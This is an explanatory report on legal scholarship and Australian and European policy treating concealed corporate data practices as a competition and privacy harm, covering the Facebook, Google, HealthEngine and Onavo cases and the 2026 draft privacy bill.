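The strongest legal support for Kemp's position comes from Germany. In 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, the country's competition authority, condemned Facebook's data terms as exploitative. The terms covered data from Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites, and applied even when people had blocked tracking in their browser. A court in Düsseldorf suspended the authority's order, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice reversed the suspension in June 2020.

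The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case in July 2023. It held that a competition authority investigating an abuse of dominance may consider whether the firm has broken data protection law. It also held that users can validly consent to a dominant firm's terms, but the firm must prove that their consent is free, and its dominance is an important factor in deciding whether it is. Users must be able to refuse data processing that the service does not need without giving up the service. The firm should offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

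The Bundeskartellamt closed the case in October 2024. Its president said that people could now use Facebook without agreeing to let Meta collect unlimited data and link it to their accounts.

The Facebook case confirms that a competition authority can treat poor privacy terms as a harm, even when the service is free. It supports Kemp's claims about concealment less, because the infringement depended on Facebook's dominance and its users' lack of choice, and fully disclosing the same terms would not have solved the problem.

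Following the mention of a fee, Meta began asking European users in November 2023 to accept personalised advertising or pay a monthly subscription. The European Commission fined the company €200 million in April 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes special duties on the largest platforms, because Meta did not offer users an equivalent service that used less of their data. A subscription makes the choice visible, as Kemp wants, but it also requires people to pay to avoid what she regards as a harm.

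American courts would probably reject the German theory, because exploitation alone does not break US monopolisation law, which relies on rivals with better offers to correct the market. The same may be true in Australia.

Kemp's argument about concealment gives a good economic reason to doubt that this will happen with privacy, but the law still requires exclusionary conduct. A plaintiff would have to argue that concealment is itself exclusionary, and show that it kept customers from a rival they would otherwise have chosen. The studies of search engines and app labels do not show this. Dina Srinivasan's argument that Facebook gained its monopoly through false promises about privacy may fit American law more easily, because such promises could have drawn users away from rivals. Kemp's definition also covers firms that make no false statement, and a case against them would be harder.

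### Can competition law work against privacy?

Douglas (2021), in *The New Antitrust/Data Privacy Law Interface*, points out that both sides of the earlier debate tended to assume that competition and privacy are compatible. She argues that they sometimes conflict, because access to people's data can help firms compete while reducing those people's privacy. Her essay appeared less than three months after Kemp's article, and its main text does not mention Kemp.

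Her leading example is a dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn profiles and told employers which of their staff might be about to leave. LinkedIn blocked hiQ, saying it was protecting users who had chosen not to broadcast changes to their profiles. hiQ replied that LinkedIn wanted to eliminate a competitor. In 2019 a US appeals court upheld a preliminary order restoring hiQ's access, having found little evidence that users expected privacy in their public profiles. Douglas notes that the FTC might have acted against LinkedIn if LinkedIn itself had disregarded users' choice in the same way.

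Kemp expects courts to favour competition when privacy and competition law conflict, because harm to a business is easier to prove than harm to privacy. She proposes that courts weigh the importance of the privacy interest against how much the conduct restricts competition, without giving either body of law priority.

Kemp could accept Douglas's proposal, which resembles her own proportionality test. She recognises the conflict in a footnote, which says that a dominant firm's strict privacy terms may be real competition on quality or a pretext for excluding rivals. But she does not explain how to tell the two apart, and Douglas's proposal also leaves most of the weighing to the judge.

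Bamberger and Corren, who do not mention Kemp, go further and argue that competition law, as authorities now apply it, works against privacy. They accept that protecting competition also protects privacy when an authority stops a firm from combining datasets, or when users are stuck with a dominant firm whose privacy is getting worse. But they say that authorities undermine privacy even in these cases by reducing it to consent and by protecting competition in the market for targeted advertising, which depends on surveillance. On their reading, the German authority objected to Facebook's data practices partly because the combined data gave it an unfair advantage in that market.

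The remedy in the Google search case supports their concern. In September 2025 the court ordered Google to give rivals certain data from its search index and from users' interactions with its search engine. Bamberger and Corren doubt that removing names and other identifiers will protect those users. The benefit to competition may also be small, if Allcott and colleagues are right that even giving Bing all of Google's search and click data would barely change market shares.

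Kemp's argument gives competition authorities partial guidance. She treats data collection as harmful to the person the data describes, so an authority that followed her would count extra collection against a remedy, even if the remedy helped rivals sell advertising. Her "race to the bottom" argument also implies that adding competitors will not improve privacy while customers cannot compare firms' privacy practices. She presents competition law as a supplement to privacy and consumer law.

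The remaining disagreement is about whether firms will ever compete seriously on privacy. Bamberger and Corren consider a market for privacy an illusion, and want legislators to limit the collection and use of personal data directly. Kemp thinks competition could improve privacy if concealment did not hold it back, but she has no example of a market where firms began competing on privacy once concealment ended. Direct limits would protect people who never read a privacy policy or change provider. Kemp's requests would help those people only if an authority intervened, or if enough other customers switched providers that firms had to improve.

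## How has the argument figured in Australian policy and law?

No Australian official document is known to cite Kemp's 2020 article. The closest link is a submission on data brokers, *Ignoring privacy practices would distort data broker issues* (Kemp and Greenleaf, 2023), which cites the article. The ACCC cited that submission in its *Digital Platform Services Inquiry Interim Report No. 8* (2024). Australian regulators and ministers have taken positions much like Kemp's, but the ACCC had proposed several of them before she responded to its first inquiry. The reforms that deal most directly with concealment change privacy or consumer law, not competition law.

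### The ACCC's first inquiry

In its preliminary report of December 2018, the ACCC proposed that merger law should mention data, that consent should be express, and that people should be able to have their data erased. Kemp and Nicholls largely supported these proposals in March 2019 and suggested how to strengthen them. They said firms should have to prove that consent was valid, and people should be able to agree to some uses of their data and refuse others. They warned that firms might avoid erasing data by claiming to still be providing a "service". They thought merger law probably already let the ACCC consider data, so the proposed change would mainly make its approach more predictable.

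They also explained why one consumer law remedy does little for privacy. At the time, an unfair term in a standard contract was void but not illegal. This helps customers when a term requires them to do something, because they can refuse. But a privacy term usually allows the firm to do something, and by the time a court declares the term void, the firm may already have collected the data and passed it on.

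The ACCC made 23 recommendations in its final report of July 2019, which Australian Competition Law's *Digital Platforms Inquiry* reproduces. The ACCC again recommended making data a factor in merger decisions. It now wanted organisations to erase data on request unless they needed it for a contract with the consumer, the law required them to keep it, or there was an overriding public interest. The contract exception leaves some room for the excuse Kemp and Nicholls had feared. The ACCC also said settings based on consent should be off by default and firms should not bundle different purposes.

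Kemp and Nicholls had asked for unbundled consent, but European data protection law had already moved in that direction, and the recommendations do not name anyone who proposed them. The overlap therefore shows agreement but does not establish influence. The ACCC was less hopeful than Kemp about data portability, which it thought was unlikely to make some platform markets much easier to enter in the short term.

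The ACCC also influenced Kemp, whose 2020 article relies heavily on its final report. When a later official document matches her argument, both may be based on the ACCC's findings.

Kemp made a submission on the final report in September 2019. According to a notice of the *Submission*, she again discussed concealed data practices and responded to nine of the report's recommendations. In 2020 she made a submission to the ACCC's inquiry into advertising technology. In its interim report, published in January 2021, the ACCC raised the idea of a common user ID, which would help advertisers measure whether their advertisements worked. The ACCC wanted a version that protected privacy, but a measure like this, which helps rival advertising firms, can also make people easier to track.

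Parliament later changed merger law, though not quite as Kemp and Nicholls had advised. They thought compulsory advance notice of acquisitions was inappropriate as long as the ACCC had to show a substantial lessening of competition. Since January 2026, firms have had to notify the ACCC of acquisitions above certain thresholds, but the test is still a substantial lessening of competition. Parliament clarified that this can include strengthening or entrenching substantial market power. The changes may make it easier to examine a dominant firm's purchase of a small rival with better privacy, but they don't specify how the ACCC should weigh privacy.

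### The Privacy Act Review and the data broker report

The government responded to the ACCC's inquiry in December 2019 by promising a review of the Privacy Act. The Attorney-General's Department published the review's report in February 2023, with 116 proposals. In September 2023 the government agreed to 38 of them and agreed in principle to another 68, including the right to erasure and a test of whether data handling is "fair and reasonable".

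Parliament raised the maximum penalties for serious privacy breaches in 2022, after large data breaches at the telecommunications company Optus and the health insurer Medibank. Kemp and Nicholls had supported higher penalties in 2019, as had the ACCC, but the data breaches are a more obvious reason for the timing.

A first round of wider reforms followed in 2024. It included a new disclosure duty and a right to sue for serious invasions of privacy, which Kemp and Nicholls had called "long overdue". HopgoodGanim Lawyers write in *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* that, from 10 December 2026, organisations may have to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. The duty addresses the consequences of data collection, which firms conceal under Kemp's definition, but the explanation will appear in policies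 that most people do not read.

Meanwhile, the ACCC had begun a five-year inquiry into digital platform services. According to a notice of Kemp's *Submission to Industry re data broker markets*, the ACCC's digital platforms division invited her to contribute on data brokers. She and Graham Greenleaf, a privacy scholar at UNSW, argued in August 2023 that the most pressing problems were unlikely to come from market power. They instead described the problems as negative externalities, which are harms to people outside a transaction. When a data broker sells information about a person to a business, that person is neither the buyer nor, in most cases, the supplier.

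Kemp and Greenleaf cited the 2020 article to support the point that more competition can lead to a "race to the bottom" without adequate regulation. They also rejected transparency as a sufficient remedy, comparing it to "explaining methods of egg production to poultry" in the hope of improving the lives of caged chickens. The emphasis differs from that of the article, in which Kemp argued that concealment stops customers from choosing better privacy. The two positions are compatible because people can at least choose a social network or a fitness tracker, while few know which brokers hold their data. Kemp and Greenleaf also kept part of the competition argument, writing that misleading claims about "de-identified" data can hinder firms that try to compete by offering better privacy.

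The ACCC's March 2024 report cites their submission to support the statement that many consumers do not know how much data firms collect about them or how those firms use it, not to support Kemp's theory of harm to competition. In its discussion of privacy and competition, the ACCC cites other scholars, including Douglas and Esayas, and an article by Jose Tomas Llanos in the same journal that published Kemp's.

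In its report, the ACCC accepted that weaker privacy may count as lower quality, and that a lack of competition can reduce a firm's incentive to protect privacy. But it called the subject "still an emerging topic in competition policy" and acknowledged experts' doubts about it. The ACCC saw several limits on how far firms can compete on privacy: consumers may know too little to choose on that basis, nobody can easily check whether a firm follows its privacy policy, and a firm that breaks its policy may escape punishment. Kemp uses much the same facts to argue that concealment harms competition.

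The industry's main objection was that data brokers can help competition. Free TV Australia, the advertising body IAB Australia and the Law Council of Australia told the ACCC that data firms help smaller businesses advertise efficiently, and that these firms compete with large platforms that have plenty of their own data. The ACCC also saw a tension between competition and privacy, since forcing a data firm to share a dataset with rivals could spread personal information further. It concluded that stronger privacy laws were the best first response to the privacy problems it had found.

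In another submission to the same inquiry, *Submission re ACCC Data Brokers Issues Paper* (2023), the privacy consultancy Salinger Consulting endorsed Kemp's research on what she calls Australia's "forgotten privacy principle", though not the 2020 article. The principle requires an organisation to collect personal information from the person concerned unless that is unreasonable or impracticable. Kemp argues that firms commonly break it when they buy extra details about customers instead of asking for them.

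### The 2026 draft privacy bill

On 31 August 2026 the government released a draft of the Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill. It would allow organisations to collect, use or disclose personal information only when doing so is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, subject to exceptions. The Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform* (2026), the consultation paper for the bill, lists the factors an organisation would have to consider:

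- what a reasonable person would expect;
- how closely the use relates to the organisation's functions or activities;
- whether the organisation has explained it clearly;
- whether less information would be enough;
- whether the person has a genuine choice;
- whether the effects on the person are proportionate to the benefits;
- the best interests of the child, where the person is a child.

No single factor is decisive. The department adds that describing a practice in a privacy policy does not by itself make the practice reasonably expected. This clearly departs from the notice and choice approach and is close to Kemp's view. The torch app that sent users' locations to advertising networks would probably fail the test whatever its policy said. A supermarket that builds detailed profiles of loyalty scheme members would be a harder case, because it could argue that the profiles relate to its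 business and benefit some members.

The draft would also require consent before an organisation trades in personal information. "Trade" includes disclosure for payment or direct marketing, so it could cover the cookies and tracking pixels that websites use to share data with advertising firms. It would generally not cover data transferred in the sale of a business, unless the data is the substantial purpose of the deal. The requirement would address part of the problem Kemp found in fertility apps. A developer would need consent to sell its users' records on their own, but usually not to include them in a sale of the company.

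Kemp would both gain and lose from the draft's changes to the direct collection rule. The draft removes the express requirement that she and Salinger Consulting rely on, and makes the source of the data one consideration in the fair and reasonable test. A broker would generally need the consent of a shop's customers to sell extra details about them. But a shop that inferred the same details from its own records would not be trading in data, and would only have to satisfy the fair and reasonable test.

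Some of the draft's provisions are narrower than the ACCC's 2019 recommendations. The ACCC wanted consent to require a clear affirmative act, but the draft would still let organisations infer consent from conduct if the person's choice is obvious. The ACCC also wanted people to have a right to erasure against every organisation covered by the Privacy Act. The draft would limit that right to large digital platforms, which *Australia would force ad tech to get consent before sharing pixels* (Rijo, 2026) describes as those over $500 million. A small fertility app would not have to erase a user's records under this right.

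The draft also allows an advertising-funded service to offer different terms to people who refuse targeted advertising, provided they still have a genuine choice. The department says this is meant to draw on European and British guidance about "consent or pay", so Australia may face the same dispute over fees that Meta has had in Europe.

In the media release *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026), the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, promised consent without "hidden terms, or take-it-or-leave-it conditions". The wording resembles Kemp's, but the release does not mention her, and the department attributes 30 of the roughly 40 proposals to the Privacy Act Review. *Australia is eyeing a world‑first 'fair and reasonable' test for data collection* (IDM, 2026), an article on the draft, describes the new test as a way around many of the loopholes that companies use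 to justify what they do with personal data.

Businesses face substantial costs if the bill passes. The law firm Allens, in *A new era for privacy* (2026), expects significant operational and compliance effects and says organisations would have to "fundamentally rethink" how they handle data. The test would also be less predictable than a list of prohibited practices, at least until the regulator and the courts had applied it. Submissions closed on 18 September 2026, and the government said it planned to introduce legislation before the end of the year. The Attorney-General's Department described the draft as subject to further government consideration.

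### Unfair trading and digital competition

The ACCC has also asked for a general ban on unfair trading practices in Australian consumer law. It first did so in 2019 and then repeatedly during the platform services inquiry, including in the final report, which the government released in June 2025. The ban matters to Kemp's argument because consumer law mainly prohibits misleading conduct, while her definition of concealed data practices does not require a false or misleading statement.

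The government announced in October 2024 that it would ban unfair trading practices, and the Treasury then consulted on the ban's design. The proposed ban would prohibit conduct that unreasonably distorts or manipulates a consumer's decisions and causes material detriment, "financial or otherwise", which could include a loss of privacy. A regulator might challenge a design like the membership screen in Pregnancy+, which described two data settings in identical words. Business groups objected that a broad ban would create uncertainty and that existing law already covers much of the conduct.

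Parliament has already dealt with a related weakness in the law by allowing courts to impose penalties for unfair terms in standard contracts. The ACCC recommended this change in 2019, and it took effect in November 2023. Kemp and Nicholls did not oppose it, but had reservations about the burden it would place on the many firms that use such contracts.

The proposed digital competition regime is the main reform that would use competition law. iTnews, in *ACCC chair argues need for digital platform reforms* (2023), reported that the ACCC had called for major reforms in September 2022. Under its plan, the government would designate certain large platforms and set binding rules for their services, to address conduct such as platforms favouring their own products, making it hard to switch, and paying for exclusive default positions. The Treasury consulted on a version of the plan between December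 2024 and February 2025, and in its final report the ACCC was still urging the government to adopt it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents American technology companies, has complained to the US government about rules of this kind that apply only to selected platforms.

In 2019, Kemp and Nicholls supported a related ACCC proposal to give people a choice of browser and search engine. They expected most people to keep choosing Google, but thought a visible choice could help rivals challenge it. Such a measure could therefore help firms that offer better privacy reach customers, but it would not by itself tell those customers what an incumbent does with their data.

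### Four cases about data

Kemp's article cites four Australian cases, most of which were still pending when it appeared. The ACCC brought three under consumer law, and the Information Commissioner brought the fourth under the Privacy Act.

| Case | What the regulator alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACCC v Google (location data) | Google's Android screens misled people about which setting controlled the collection of their location data | The ACCC won in part in April 2021; penalty of A$60 million in August 2022 |
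| ACCC v Google (DoubleClick) | A 2016 notice misled account holders about Google's plan to combine their account data with their activity on other websites | The Federal Court dismissed the case in December 2022 |
| ACCC v HealthEngine | A medical booking service gave patients' details to insurance brokers without adequate disclosure, and withheld or edited reviews | HealthEngine admitted liability; penalty of A$2.9 million in August 2020 |
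| Information Commissioner v Facebook | Facebook disclosed users' data to a quiz app for purposes other than those for which it collected the data, and failed to protect it | Settled in December 2024 with a A$50 million payment scheme and no court finding |

The location case concerned two Google settings. "Location History" was off by default, but "Web & App Activity" was on by default and also allowed Google to collect location data. The court held that some reasonable users would have thought Google would not keep such data while Location History was off. The ACCC did not have to show that every reasonable user would make this mistake, and it won even though Google had disclosed the second setting elsewhere. It failed on some other allegations. The case shows that a regulator can prove concealment when a firm's screens create a specific false impression.

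The DoubleClick case came closer to Kemp's broader argument, but the ACCC lost. DoubleClick was an advertising technology company that Google bought in 2008. In 2016 Google asked account holders to click "I agree" to a notice about new features. Agreeing allowed Google to link their accounts with their activity on other sites that used its advertising technology. The ACCC argued that people could not have properly understood the change. The court found that the notice was not misleading and that Google had obtained informed consent. It therefore also rejected the claim that Google had broken a promise not to reduce users' rights without their explicit consent.

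The legal test is what a notice would convey to a reasonable person in the audience. Kemp relies on evidence that many people do not read or understand such notices, but that evidence does not make an accurate notice misleading. A firm can therefore comply with consumer law even if most of its customers do not know what it does with their data. The decision shows why Kemp and the ACCC want rules that do not depend on proving deception, though it does not disprove her economic argument.

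HealthEngine is a simpler example. Over about four years, it gave insurance brokers the names, contact details and dates of birth of more than 135,000 patients and earned over A$1.8 million from the arrangements. Patients booking a doctor's appointment had little reason to expect a call from an insurance broker. But because HealthEngine admitted the conduct, the case did little to settle how much disclosure would have been enough. The penalty also covered its treatment of patient reviews.

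In the Facebook case, the Commissioner did not need to prove that anyone had been misled. Only 53 people in Australia installed the quiz app, "This Is Your Digital Life", but it could also request data about their friends, and the Commissioner alleged that this exposed about 311,000 Australians. She argued that Facebook's design had prevented users from exercising reasonable choice and control. Privacy law suited that complaint better than consumer law, but the case ended after more than four years without a ruling on the complaint.

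A later case comes closest to connecting concealment with competition. In July 2023 the Federal Court ordered two Facebook subsidiaries to pay A$20 million over Onavo Protect, a free app they had promoted as a way to keep data safe. They had not adequately disclosed that Facebook would use data from the app for its own commercial purposes, including market research. When the ACCC began the case in 2020, it said this research included identifying companies Facebook might buy. This is a plausible example of Kemp's argument that firms can use concealed data to protect their market power, but the court decided the case under consumer law and did not have to consider whether the conduct had harmed competition.
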